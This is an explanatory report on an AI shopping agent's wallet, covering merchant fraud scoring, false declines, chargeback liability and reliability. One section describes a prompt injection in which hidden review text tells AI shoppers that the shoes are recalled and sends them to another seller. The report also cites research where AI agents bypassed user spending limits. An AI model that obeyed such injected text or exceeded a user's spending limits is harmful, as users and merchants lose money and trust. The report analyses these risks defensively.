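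The wallet works at ordinary shops because it needs so little from the checkout page. Instant Checkout needed more, but it also provided more information to the merchant's side. According to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, a payment request in that system had to contain the payment method, the billing address, an allowance that set limits on the payment, and a field for risk signals. A merchant's payment provider could read these automatically because they always arrived in the same format.

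A card form has no equivalent fields. The dot can enter the token, but it has nowhere to write that it belongs to OpenAI or that the user approved the order two minutes ago with a fingerprint. Adding these fields would require every shop to change its checkout, which the wallet was supposed to avoid.

OpenAI sends some of the missing information through the web requests instead, as signatures and signals about the user in the Forwarded header. These arrive at the merchant's edge service or web server, but the fraud system usually gets its information from other sources. The shop sends it the order details, and a script on the page may collect facts about the browser. The script can't read the headers the browser sent with its request, so it can't see the signature.

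The shop therefore has to connect the signature check to its fraud system. The edge service needs to pass on the result of the check, the shop has to store it with the order, and the fraud system needs a rule for using it. If any of these steps is missing, the shop may verify a bot's signature and then score its order as if an unknown visitor had placed it.

A merchant could avoid much of this by building a separate way for agents to order. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* recommends dedicated interfaces through which certified agents can browse, confirm what the user wants and pay. Large retailers may find that worthwhile, but a small shoe shop with a handful of agent orders a month probably won't. The wallet is most useful to that shop's customers because the shop doesn't have to build anything.

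The payment provider handles the token for every shop it serves. If the card network told the provider that a token belonged to an agent, the provider could tell the merchants, which would be simpler than having each one read web signatures. But merchants would need that notice before they score the order. Some score it before asking the issuer for approval, so a notice that arrived with the issuer's reply would come too late to stop them from declining the sale.

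## How fraud scoring declines a legitimate agent purchase

Once a dot has filled in the card form, the merchant's fraud system estimates how likely the order is to be fraudulent. A legitimate agent purchase can score badly because it shares features with fraud, including an unfamiliar card number and a device that many buyers seem to be using. Agents probably place so few orders at most shops that declining them all costs the merchant little.

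### How an order gets its score

Fraud scoring compares a new order with earlier orders whose outcome the merchant knows. Some systems use rules that the merchant's staff write, and others use a machine-learning model trained on past orders. Many combine the two. They usually consider:

- Device and address history. Earlier orders from the same browser or to the same address count in the customer's favor if nobody disputed them.
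- Distance. The system estimates the visitor's location from the IP address and compares it with the delivery address.
- Age of the email account. Fraudsters often create a new account for each attempt, so one that has existed for years is reassuring.
- Repeated use. One card with several names, or one device with several cards, suggests that someone is working through stolen details.
- Basket contents. Phones and gift cards are easy to resell, so they carry more risk than a single pair of running shoes.

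All of these signals can have innocent explanations. A birthday present may go to an address far from the buyer, and a family may use several cards on one tablet. The system therefore weighs the signals together, and a good history can outweigh an odd signal. A customer who has received five orders at the same house can probably place a sixth while traveling abroad.

Some systems estimate several risks separately. Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* lists four risks that its fraud tool, Radar, can report for agent payments: a fraudulent dispute, card testing, a stolen card and a decline by the card issuer.

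### Scoring before or after the issuer's decision

A merchant can score an order before its payment provider contacts the issuer. *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) describes one such arrangement, announced four days after the wallet's launch. Spreedly connects merchants to payment providers, and those merchants can now add Riskified's fraud decision as a step before the payment. They can then approve the order, decline it or ask for more verification.

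A merchant that scores a payment before sending it to the card issuer keeps suspicious payments away from the issuer, but decides without the issuer's information. If the merchant scores the payment after the issuer's decision, it usually knows whether the security code and billing address match the issuer's records. However, the issuer may already have notified the user of the charge by the time the merchant declines the order.

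A cancellation can come even later. When an issuer approves an online purchase, it often only reserves the money, and the merchant collects it when the goods ship. The merchant can use the time in between to review orders with middling scores:

1. The shop's website confirms the order for the shoes, and the dot reports that the purchase is complete.
2. The fraud system puts the order in a queue for review.
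3. An employee looks at the order and may try to contact the customer.
4. If the employee isn't satisfied, the shop cancels the order and releases the reserved money.

A dot's order may look suspicious to the reviewer too. Contacting the customer won't necessarily resolve the suspicion, because the last four digits on their physical card may not match the token's.

The user might also learn of the cancellation late. With Instant Checkout, the merchant told ChatGPT whether it had accepted the order, and ChatGPT told the user, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. A dot has to read the outcome from the shop's website, and the shop may announce a later cancellation only by email.

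Retrying a declined purchase could make it look more like fraud. If the dot places the same order with a new token, the fraud system may record a second card from the same device within minutes of the decline, which is a common pattern in card testing.

### What an agent purchase changes

The table compares what a shop is likely to record when a returning customer buys the shoes and when the customer's dot buys them. The last column is an inference from tests of ChatGPT Agent and from the wallet's design.

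| Signal | Customer buys in person | Dot buys for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Card | A number the shop has charged before | A token, possibly new for each purchase |
| Device | The customer's own phone or laptop | A cloud browser that resembles those of other customers' agents |
| Network location | Usually near the delivery address | A data center that may be far away |
| Browsing | Several pages, with pauses, and perhaps earlier visits | A short visit and a form filled in quickly |
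| Email account, delivery address and basket | The customer's usual details | The same, if the dot uses those details |

If the token is new each time, the shop can't connect the order with the customer's earlier card payments, though the issuer can because every charge goes to the same card account.

A simulation suggests that this history may improve fraud detection more than details about the agent do. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, trained a fraud model on synthetic transactions and added invented details about agents. Adding customers' spending patterns, the timing of their purchases and their past dealings with merchants raised the model's average F1 score from 52.12% to 67.49%. Adding details about the agent, such as its identity and spending limit, raised it only to 69.46%.

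The agent details came last, when there may have been less left to improve, and none of the transactions was real. Still, the result suggests that a merchant needs a way to connect the agent's order to the customer's history, such as an account login or a familiar email address, and shouldn't replace that history with the agent's name.

The shared device can trigger rules about repeated use. For example, a shop might allow three different cards per device per day. If dots share a browser fingerprint as often as ChatGPT Agent did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the shop might accept the first three customers who send a dot and decline the fourth, regardless of that customer's own record.

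Fraud vendors raised concerns about losing data on browsing behavior when OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let customers buy without visiting the shop's website. Xavier Sheikrojan, director of risk intelligence at Signifyd, told TechRound that an agent's order can arrive "stripped of the behavioural and contextual signals" that retailers use to detect fraud. A dot does visit the website, so the shop can record the agent's behavior. A fraud system that assumes a person was at the keyboard may handle this behavior worse than missing data.

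Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* argued that OpenAI would have to give merchants information such as the end user's IP address, behavior and device, or fraud could make agent purchases a net loss for everyone involved. Riskified sells a remedy for that problem, but the request is reasonable because a merchant can't recover this information from a cloud browser.

The Forwarded header that OpenAI's Playbook mentions may meet part of this request. This header commonly passes on a visitor's original IP address when a request comes through a relay. If OpenAI uses it that way, a shop could compare the delivery address with the user's location instead of the data center's.

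Worldpay's *Agentic commerce fraud* estimates that 80% of fraud signals will stay the same. That is a vendor's estimate, and counting signals doesn't show how much each one matters. If a shop relies heavily on the device and the card's history, losing those two signals could change more decisions than the remaining 80% can correct.

### When declining a good order pays

A fairly small risk of fraud can be enough for a merchant to decline an order, because one fraud usually costs more than one good sale earns.

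Suppose the $90 running shoes cost the shop $70, so a good sale earns $20. If the buyer used a stolen card, the shop loses the shoes and has to return the payment. With another $30 for shipping, fees and staff time, the fraud costs it $100. These figures are invented, but merchants commonly bear the loss, and OpenAI left chargebacks and refunds to them under Instant Checkout.

If *p* is the probability that the order is fraudulent, accepting it earns the shop, on average:

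20 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 20 − 120*p*

Declining the order earns nothing, so the shop should accept it when 20 − 120*p* is above zero, which means when *p* is below 20/120, or 16.7%. At that threshold, the profit from five good sales equals the loss from one fraud. An order with a 20% fraud risk is four times as likely to be legitimate as fraudulent, but the shop should still decline it.

The threshold depends on the merchant's costs. An electronics shop that earns $5 on a sale and loses $100 on a fraud should decline any order with a fraud risk above 5/105, or 4.8%. If a dot's orders have an estimated fraud risk of 10%, the shoe shop should accept them and the electronics shop should decline them, even if both use the same fraud vendor.

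Declining an honest customer can also lose the merchant future business. If the shoe shop loses $30 of future profit each time this happens, its threshold for declining an order rises to 33.3%. A merchant that ignores this cost will decline too many orders.

A shop can also send an order to manual review. If a review costs $5 and is always right, the shoe shop should review orders with a fraud risk between 5% and 75%, accept those below and decline those above. This is why a shop may prefer a delay and a possible cancellation to an immediate refusal, although real reviewers make mistakes, especially with customers who resemble bots.

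### Why a few agent orders make little difference

A second invented example shows how a sensible rule can block every agent purchase. The shoe shop receives 10,000 orders, 100 (1%) of them fraudulent. Its software puts an "automated" flag on 90% of the fraudulent orders, 2% of good orders from people and all good orders from agents. The shop applies the 16.7% rule automatically.

If no honest customers use agents, the flag marks 90 fraudulent orders and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. A flagged order has a 31% chance (90/288) of being fraudulent, so the shop declines it. Declining all 288 flagged orders costs the shop $3,960 in lost sales but prevents $9,000 in fraud.

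Honest agents change the mixture:

| Agents' share of good orders | Good orders flagged | Fraudulent orders flagged | Fraud among flagged orders | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 198 | 90 | 31.3% | Decline |
| 1% | 295 | 90 | 23.4% | Decline |
| 2.6% | 450 | 90 | 16.7% | Either |
| 5% | 683 | 90 | 11.6% | Accept |

If agents place 5% of the 9,900 good orders, the flag marks all 495 of those orders and 2% of the other 9,405, about 188. The flagged group then contains 683 good orders and 90 fraudulent ones, so 11.6% of it is fraud, and the shop should accept the whole group. The decision changes from declining to accepting when agents place about 2.6% of good orders.

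Below that share, the problem is much more visible to customers than to the merchant. When agents place 1% of good orders, the shop's overall rate of false declines rises from 2% to about 3%, which its managers may hardly notice. But the shop declines all 99 agent purchases, so users find that the dot never works there.

Real fraud systems combine many signals, so a familiar email account or delivery address might keep some of these orders from being declined. The example applies best to shops where a single sign of automation decides the outcome. Because the launch was so limited, ChatGPT Wallet purchases alone are unlikely to bring many shops to the 2.6% level soon.

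### Why a signature helps more than waiting

The problem in the example arises because one flag covers two very different groups of orders. A verified signature lets the shop separate honest agents' orders from other flagged orders and accept them long before they reach 2.6% of its sales.

Suppose that, in the shop where agents place 1% of good orders, all of those agent orders are signed and no fraudulent orders are. The shop can then accept the 99 signed orders and earn $1,980. It still declines the other 286 flagged orders because 90 of them are fraudulent.

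Signatures still help when agents are common. At a 5% agent share, the shop without signatures accepts all 773 flagged orders and nets $4,662, after earning $13,662 on the good orders and losing $9,000 to fraud. With signatures, it accepts only the 495 agent orders and earns $9,900. Waiting for agents to become common would eventually stop the false declines, but the shop would then accept fraud it used to catch.

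The shop might not notice that the mix of honest and fraudulent automated orders had changed. Worldpay expects regularly retrained fraud models to learn what legitimate agents look like from the transactions they process, which can happen at shops that accept some agent orders. A shop that declines them all never finds out which were honest, because only completed sales can be disputed. Automated orders would still look dangerous in its records. A vendor with many customers could learn from other shops that accept agent orders.

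A signed order can still be fraudulent. Ravelin, a fraud detection company, separates the question of whether the agent is good from whether the user behind it is. The signature helps with the first question. A thief who has taken over a ChatGPT account could send a genuine dot if they also got through the wallet's security check.

In the 5% example, the shop should accept signed orders until fraud reaches 16.7% of them, or 99 out of 594. That is almost as many frauds as the shop receives from all sources. A shop with few agent orders can tolerate far fewer. If it had 99 good signed orders, 20 fraudulent ones would be enough to pass that rate.

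A compromised agent may be hard to catch. Signifyd's *Agentic commerce fraud* warns that when criminals take over a customer's agent, their purchases often look clean, fast and successful. In Ogunsusi's simulation, the system detected every order that exceeded the agent's permitted scope but only 72.27% of orders from compromised agents. Orders outside the permitted scope were easier to detect because the system could check them against a stated limit, whereas catching a compromised agent required recognizing unusual behavior within those limits.

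A merchant therefore has good reason to use the signature to remove the penalty for automation while keeping its other checks. For example, the fraud system could ignore the data-center address and fast typing but still check whether the email account is new or the order is unusually large, such as twelve pairs of shoes.

### What fraud vendors say they have changed

OpenAI's fraud-prevention partners had begun adapting to agents before the wallet existed. Their product announcements describe new features merchants can buy, but don't show how many merchants use those features or how dots fare with them.

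In August 2025, Forter (2025) said it could more precisely identify browsing and shopping by different types of agents and link that activity to the person behind the agent. If this works for dots, it would address the shared-device problem by letting the system count cards per person. Forter also offers merchants a dashboard of agent activity.

Biometric Update's *Forter introduces new identity monitoring capabilities for agentic commerce* reports that Forter recorded an 18,510% rise in agent traffic from one day to the next after the launch of ChatGPT Agent. Without the starting number, this doesn't show that agents were common, since a rise from 10 visits to 1,861 would produce the same percentage. The figure also measures visits rather than orders.

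PYMNTS's *Riskified and HUMAN Partner to Prevent Fraud by AI Shopping Agents* describes three Riskified tools. AI Agent Approve lets merchants and AI buyers communicate with Riskified's platform. AI Agent Intelligence shows merchants which orders came from shopping agents. AI Agent Policy Builder detects return abuse, promotion abuse and buying for resale. Pincovski adds that merchants can use a policy builder to set rules for agents.

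Riskified developed these tools with HUMAN, one of the companies that verify OpenAI's signatures. The partnership could help with the gap between checking a signature and scoring an order if HUMAN passes the result on. The arrangement with Spreedly lets merchants use the tools without changing payment providers.

Signifyd recommends that merchants manage fraud without blocking legitimate orders from agents by watching for drift in an agent's behavior, misuse of the access a customer has delegated, and warning signs after the purchase. Checks after the purchase could reduce refusals at checkout but could also lead to more late cancellations.

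**Sardine** is the fourth fraud vendor that OpenAI named. Neither Pogorelec nor Newsroom America describes any change that it made for the wallet.

Worldpay says older fraud tools are likely to flag shopping agents as bots, and it predicts a substantial rise in false declines for merchants that don't adapt. Worldpay has an interest in that prediction because it promotes Ravelin's fraud detection in the same article. The mechanism is still plausible, and the "automated" flag in the example works this way.

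### What the payment providers offer

Stripe has published more about its work on agents than the other two payment providers. It says telling a customer's authorized agent from a malicious bot is becoming more important because both are "nonhuman traffic making purchases". Radar now scores payments made through Stripe Checkout, the company's ready-made payment page, on how likely they are to come from a malicious bot. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe — Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (2026), merchants can use the score to block automated purchases of limited-edition goods or send rapid series of orders for review.

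This score is more useful than a check for whether the buyer is human. As sysdesign-wiki explains, checkouts used to treat a lack of mouse movement and a lack of pauses on a page as signs of a bot, and blocking all bots was uncontroversial. The new score has to distinguish among visitors that all show these signs. A merchant can still undo the score's benefit with a rule that blocks every automated order.

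Stripe also offers Shared Payment Tokens, which let an agent pay with a customer's saved payment method and carry Radar's risk signals. Stripe has extended them to agent tokens from Visa and Mastercard, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. Etsy and Urban Outfitters use Shared Payment Tokens for agent payments.

A ChatGPT Wallet purchase doesn't automatically get this treatment, because an ordinary card form has no field for Stripe's signals. If the shop uses Stripe, Radar can still score the payment, but with less information than a Shared Payment Token would provide.

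Stripe reports "near zero" fraud rates on agent sales for Coach, Kate Spade and Ashley Furniture, where it controls more of the process. sysdesign-wiki points out that Stripe gave no baseline for comparison. The fraud rate also means little without the share of legitimate orders that were approved, because a shop could bring fraud close to zero by declining most orders.

The most specific evidence for Adyen and Checkout.com is still their work on Verifiable Intent, but it doesn't show that either company has changed how it scores wallet purchases.

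### What the Playbook asks merchants to do

In the risk part of its Commerce Partner Playbook, OpenAI asks businesses to work with their payment and risk providers to reduce unnecessary declines, Newsroom America reports. Pogorelec describes the aim as spotting agent purchases. This is a vaguer task than letting an agent through a firewall, where OpenAI can name the exact setting to change.

A merchant that took up the request would probably need to settle four things with its provider:

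- whether the result of the signature check reaches the fraud system before it scores the order
- which rules should stop counting against a verified agent, such as limits on cards per device
- how the system will recognize the individual customer behind the agent
- what reviewers should do when a signed order looks odd, so that they don't cancel it for being automated

A large retailer can ask its vendor for these changes and test them. A small shop usually uses the fraud settings its payment provider supplies, so it probably has to wait for the provider to change the defaults for everyone.

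OpenAI published the Playbook 13 days before Thanksgiving, at the start of the busiest shopping season in the US, when merchants may be reluctant to loosen fraud rules. Pincovski reports that in Spreedly's own transactions, declines for suspected fraud averaged 31% more per day during the 2025 Cyber Five (Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday) than on a typical November day, while payment attempts rose by 20%. Declines per attempt therefore rose by about 9%. The figures don't show how many of the extra declines were mistakes.

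### Measuring false declines

More than half of consumers have experienced a false decline, according to *56% of Consumers Have Faced a False Payment Decline* (2026) from PYMNTS, a payments trade publication. PYMNTS also suggests that merchants may gain more revenue by approving good customers than by tightening their fraud controls further.

The survey figure is a share of people, so it can't be used as the failure rate for orders. If everyone had placed 50 orders, each with the same independent risk, a false decline rate of 1.6% would be enough to affect 56% of people. With 500 orders each, a rate of 0.16% would be enough. Customers may also count refusals unrelated to suspected fraud, because shops and banks often don't explain why a payment failed.

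Merchants find the false-decline rate hard to measure too. They usually learn of an accepted fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, but a false decline produces no dispute. They can count the customers who complain or reorder successfully, but not those who buy elsewhere.

A more reliable method is to accept a small random sample of the orders the system would have declined and see which ones are disputed, which would take weeks or months. In the shoe shop with no agents, a 10% sample would contain about 20 good orders and 9 fraudulent ones. The shop would earn $396 on the good orders and lose $900 on the fraudulent ones, so the test would cost about $500 for every 10,000 orders.

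If agents placed 1% of the shop's good orders, a 10% sample would include only about ten agent orders. To identify them, the shop would need to have stored the signature check result with each order. A fraud vendor or payment provider could combine results from thousands of shops, so it would be much better able to publish a rate.

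## Who bears the loss when an agent purchase is disputed

A merchant that accepts a dot's order can lose the money weeks later if the cardholder disputes the charge. In the United States, merchants usually bear the loss when an online card purchase is fraudulent or the goods are faulty. It is much less clear who pays when the agent orders the wrong thing, the user approves the purchase, and the shop delivers what was ordered.

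### How a chargeback works

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. The details vary by network, but a dispute usually runs like this:

1. The cardholder tells the issuer what went wrong. If the goods were faulty, the issuer normally expects the cardholder to have contacted the shop first.
2. The issuer files the dispute under a code that states the reason, and often credits the cardholder while the case is open.
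3. The money goes back through the card network from the merchant's payment provider, which takes it from the merchant and usually adds a fee.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was valid.
5. The issuer considers the evidence. If the two sides still disagree, the network can make the final decision.

Merchants don't always learn why they lost a dispute. Since March 2026, those that use Shopify's payment service have been able to read any memo from the cardholder's bank explaining its reasons, according to Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026).

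The issuer usually bears the loss from fraud when a customer pays with a chip card at a shop's terminal, but the merchant usually bears it when the customer pays online. The main exception is an online purchase where the issuer has confirmed the buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, which normally moves the loss to the issuer. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, attributes 3-D Secure to the early years of e-commerce, when online card payments grew faster than fraud controls.

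Agents typically fail a standard 3-D Secure challenge, so a merchant that skips the challenge to let one through may also give up its protection against fraud losses. The wallet has its own security check, but it isn't clear whether any issuer will take on the loss because of that check. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a trend forecast, describes agent payments as ordinary online payments in which liability stays with the merchant. *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce*, from the payments company IXOPAY, explains that issuers won't share the risk until they can verify the buyer's identity, intent and authorization within the transaction. Both accounts fit the way online fraud losses are usually assigned, though neither source is a card network's rulebook.

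### Three different complaints

The cardholder's complaint determines what evidence the merchant needs. Disputes over agent purchases still use the card networks' standard codes, according to *User Consent in Agentic Payments*, a guide from Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software.

| Complaint | Closest standard codes | What the wallet's terms provide | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
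| "I did not authorize this" | Visa 10.4, Mastercard 4837 | The card's existing protections for eligible disputes | The merchant, unless it can prove approval or the loss has moved to the issuer |
| "The goods were faulty" | Visa 13.3, Mastercard 4853 | The same protections; the merchant handles returns | The merchant |
| "The agent bought the wrong thing" | None designed for it | No known provision for an agent's mistake | Unsettled, but probably the user if the shop refuses a return |

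Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, and the card networks' policies generally reduce it to zero. A charge is unauthorized if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A charge made by a thief who took over a ChatGPT account and got past the security check would fit that definition. A charge made by a dot that misunderstood its user fits poorly, because the user gave the dot authority to shop and approved the payment. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a US trade group, concluded after a meeting with banks, merchants and consumer advocates that it is unclear how existing consumer protection rules apply to agent payments.

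Faulty goods are the simplest case. If the sole comes off the running shoes after a week, it doesn't matter whether the buyer or the agent filled in the checkout form. OpenAI's own example of an eligible dispute is a defective item.

Chargeflow's list shows no network with a published dispute category for an agent's bad judgment. A user could claim that the purchase was unauthorized or that the goods were not as described, but neither claim is true if the user approved the basket and the shop described the shoes correctly. Shlomit Wagman writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that no rule currently decides who should bear this loss. It could fall on the user who gave an unclear instruction, the AI company whose model misread it, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes similar uncertainty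 in the UK.

American Express may be an exception. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* says that ACE, which American Express launched in April 2026, includes the first agent purchase protection from a card network. It isn't clear which mistakes that protection covers or whether it extends to ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI has promised only the card's existing protections for ChatGPT Wallet purchases.

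### What the approval record can prove

The approval record covers the items, the total and the selected card, and shows that someone passed a security check for that purchase. Newsroom America describes the creation of this record but no procedure for a merchant or issuer to request a copy. OpenAI presumably holds it. A court could order OpenAI to hand it over, but a merchant usually has only a few weeks to answer a chargeback.

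A merchant would want the record because permission to use an agent isn't permission for everything the agent buys. Chargeflow advises merchants to prove consent for each disputed order, using evidence of the delegation, the approved cart and the agent's identity. A shop that stored the result of its signature check can show that the agent was OpenAI's. OpenAI holds the evidence of the delegation and the approved cart, but a shop that received a signed mandate would have its own copy.

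Shopify began giving its merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agent orders on 25 November, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). That evidence may not cover orders that a dot places through a shop's ordinary checkout, since the shop might not know that an agent placed them.

A merchant can also defeat a fraud claim under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule by showing that the disputed order shares details, such as the device and the delivery address, with earlier purchases that the customer didn't dispute. Chargeflow reports that since 24 October 2026 Visa has counted purchases from more than one merchant, which helps when the customer is new to a shop. But if a dot places the order through its cloud browser, the device won't match the laptop its user shopped on before.

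The approval record would be most useful against a user who approved a purchase and later denies it. It wouldn't settle every denied purchase, because a relative with access to the user's phone might have passed the check. It also wouldn't help in a dispute over faulty goods, where both sides agree that the user bought them.

### The right total but the wrong size

Suppose the user wears a size 10 and asks a dot to buy the $90 running shoes. The dot selects size 9, which costs the same. The user sees the expected shoes at the expected price, approves the purchase with Face ID and receives a pair that doesn't fit. How useful the approval record is in a dispute depends on how it describes the shoes.

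| Size in the approval record | Size in the shop's order | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | The user approved the wrong size |
| Not stated | 9 | The user approved the shoes and the price, but not necessarily the size |
| 10 | 9 | The dot ordered something different from what the user approved |

If the record lists size 9, the merchant has a strong defense because it sold what the user approved. The user's best option is to return the shoes under the shop's normal policy.

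If the record doesn't include the size, it still helps against a claim of fraud. The shop can also show that its checkout received an order for size 9 and that it shipped size 9. But nobody can prove that the user accepted that size, so the record doesn't show whether the user or the agent made the mistake.

An approval record for size 10 is the hardest to interpret. It would support the user's complaint about the dot, but the merchant shipped the size 9 that the dot ordered. The issuer would have to decide whether approving a size 10 authorized payment for a size 9, and the standard codes don't cover that question. The user might have a better claim against OpenAI than against the merchant, but a chargeback takes money from the merchant.

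Mistakes like this can happen without a malfunction. Retail Today's *Agentic Commerce and the Risk of Increasing Chargebacks* warns that an AI system might misinterpret a product name or description. For example, an agent might mistake a UK size 9 for a US size 9 and order men's shoes about a size too large.

### How a web page can misdirect a verified agent

A dot can also buy the wrong thing because of a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker puts text on a web page to change what an AI agent does. The attack works because the agent's language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and it has no completely reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

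The attacker might post a product review with a sentence in white letters on a white background. A person wouldn't see it, but a dot that reads the page's text might. The attacker could use the sentence to tell AI shoppers that the shop has recalled these shoes and that they should buy a different pair from another seller. If the dot treats this as true, it goes to the other seller and fills a basket there.

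The other shop would receive a valid signature and, if the user approves the purchase, a genuine payment token, but neither can show why the dot chose those shoes.

Even without hidden text, an agent can find a dishonest seller. Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, found fake websites imitating British retailers in ChatGPT's recommended shopping results, according to the payments magazine The Green Sheet. The wallet would hide the user's real card number from such a site, but the user could still pay for shoes that never arrive. The user could ask for a chargeback, and if the fake shop had disappeared, the shop's payment provider would usually have to cover the loss.

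Spending limits set by users aren't a complete defense. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the leading AI models they tested could bypass them, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### What the user's check can catch

OpenAI's wallet requires a security check for every purchase, which substantially answers these concerns. A dot can't supply its user's face or fingerprint, so even a misdirected dot needs the user's approval to pay. If hidden text causes it to add a $40 warranty to the shoes, the user sees an extra item and a total of $130. The check can also stop a purchase the user never asked for or a second order for the same shoes.

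It works less well when the mistake looks plausible:

- The basket may contain the right product in the wrong size or color.
- The seller may be a convincing imitation of a real shop.
- The screen may not show every condition of the sale, such as a ban on returns.
- The user may approve without reading, especially after twenty purchases without a problem.

The dot might also change the basket after the user approves it. A token limited to $90 at that shop would prevent a more expensive purchase, but not a swap for another $90 pair.

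The check's role will change if OpenAI lets users delegate purchases entirely. Users would approve limits in advance, with what OpenAI calls enhanced safeguards, including biometric checks. A fingerprint could confirm that the user had set a $100 limit for shoes, but nobody would check the shoe size before the purchase went through.

### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, about seven weeks before the wallet's launch, six banks warned that shopping with AI agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of private data. They were Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks said their customers were enthusiastic about agents but unsure whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong. They also thought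 the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections.

The banks warned that agents might ask customers for their card details and type them directly into websites. ChatGPT Wallet largely avoids that by using tokens. The banks also worried that agents might steer people to payment methods with weaker protections, which is less of a concern with ChatGPT Wallet because it accepts only credit cards.

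The banks want to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including a requirement to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction. This would give merchants information that they don't get from an ordinary card form. The banks have their own interest in the issue because they handle their customers' complaints and sometimes pay for fraud. Reuters reports no figures for losses on agent purchases, so the banks' warning shows what they expect, not how often purchases go wrong.

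In November, Citi, PNC and Citizens told US customers that customers are responsible when an outside agent uses their bank accounts, according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Regulators are reportedly examining whether such policies are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). These policies concern agents that operate inside bank accounts, so they don't settle who pays for a disputed ChatGPT Wallet purchase.

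### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that better proof of authorization won't solve the problem because "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". In Wagman's example, an agent planning a family vacation on a $5,000 budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that leaves out checked bags. Every payment is authorized and every business delivers what the agent ordered, but the family gets a trip it didn't want.

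In the example, nobody reviews each booking. A ChatGPT Wallet user could notice the wrong weekend before paying. But Wagman expects approval of individual purchases to disappear, and considers an agent that needs it little more than a faster checkout button. The same problem can also occur on a smaller scale when the user does approve the purchase, as with the shoes in the wrong size.

Wagman proposes three remedies:

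- Instructions that record the user's priorities as well as a budget, such as a rule against buying anything nonrefundable without asking.
- An agreement in advance on who bears each kind of loss, perhaps whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.
- A duty of loyalty, so that an agent's provider can't favor merchants that pay it.

OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases for now, which removes one such conflict of interest, but Wagman points out that business models change.

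Some companies are working on better records of what users want. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent agreed to and holds riskier choices until a person approves them. If the airline and the agent both used it, the agent might need a person's approval before buying the nonrefundable flights.

Mastercard accepts much of Wagman's diagnosis. Its *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* says that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability no longer hold when agents act for users. In another report, Mastercard says that a payment may be technically authorized even if it isn't what the user intended. Its Verifiable Intent format could preserve better evidence of the user's instructions, but someone would still have to decide whether the agent followed them and who should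 pay if it didn't.

Visa emphasizes its agent-specific tokens and its vetting of agents. These make it harder for a thief to impersonate an agent but don't help much if a genuine agent chooses badly, a problem Visa has said it wants to address. OpenAI relies on the user's approval and the card's existing protections, but neither makes clear who bears the loss when an approved purchase turns out to be a mistake.

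### Why unclear liability encourages stricter filters

A merchant has to decide whether to accept an agent's order before anyone knows whether it will be disputed. A larger expected loss lowers the fraud risk the merchant should tolerate. Agents' mistakes also add a kind of loss that fraud scoring isn't built to predict, because the customer, the card and the agent are all genuine. A merchant that can't tell which agent orders will go wrong may find it easier to refuse them all.

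Card networks also monitor how often customers dispute a merchant's sales, and a merchant with too many disputes can face penalties or lose the ability to accept cards. Chargeflow reports that Visa's monitoring makes no separate allowance for agent orders. Disputes that a merchant settles early may still count in its figures. According to *Updated Chargeback Rate Calculation*, Shopify's chargeback rate now includes disputes resolved through Visa's rapid resolution program.

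The effect on a typical shop would be small at first. Suppose customers dispute 50 of a shop's 10,000 orders, or 0.5%. If dots place another 100 orders and their users dispute five, the shop's overall rate rises only to 0.54%. A shop has more reason to worry if it is already close to a network's limit or expects agent orders to grow quickly.

Merchants have options short of blocking every agent. Retail Today suggests putting a cancellation link in the order email, which would let a user who notices the wrong size stop the order before it ships. It also suggests extra verification for expensive or risky orders. That could work if the shop contacts the user directly, but a puzzle at checkout would probably stop the agent. A shop could also accept agents for most products but not for goods customers can't return.

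Clearer liability rules could give merchants a reason to admit agents. Wagman draws a comparison with the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry made whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bear some counterfeit card losses. A network could similarly move some losses to the issuer when a merchant has verified the agent and received proof of the user's approval. Merchants would then benefit from connecting signature checks to their fraud systems. But the companies writing these standards would have to agree on who pays, and Wagman expects each of them to want someone else to bear the losses.

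## How reliably an agent can complete a purchase

By early December 2026, three weeks after ChatGPT Wallet launched, apparently no one had published its purchase success rate or a test naming a shop where a Wallet purchase worked or failed. The available evidence comes from other agents and from tests that cover only part of a purchase.

### Reports since the launch

OpenAI's launch video shows a dot completing an order, but a demonstration can't show how often dots succeed. OpenAI limited access at first to learn. It is best placed to publish a completion rate because it knows which purchases its users approved, but even OpenAI might overcount successes, since a shop that later cancels an order may tell only the customer.

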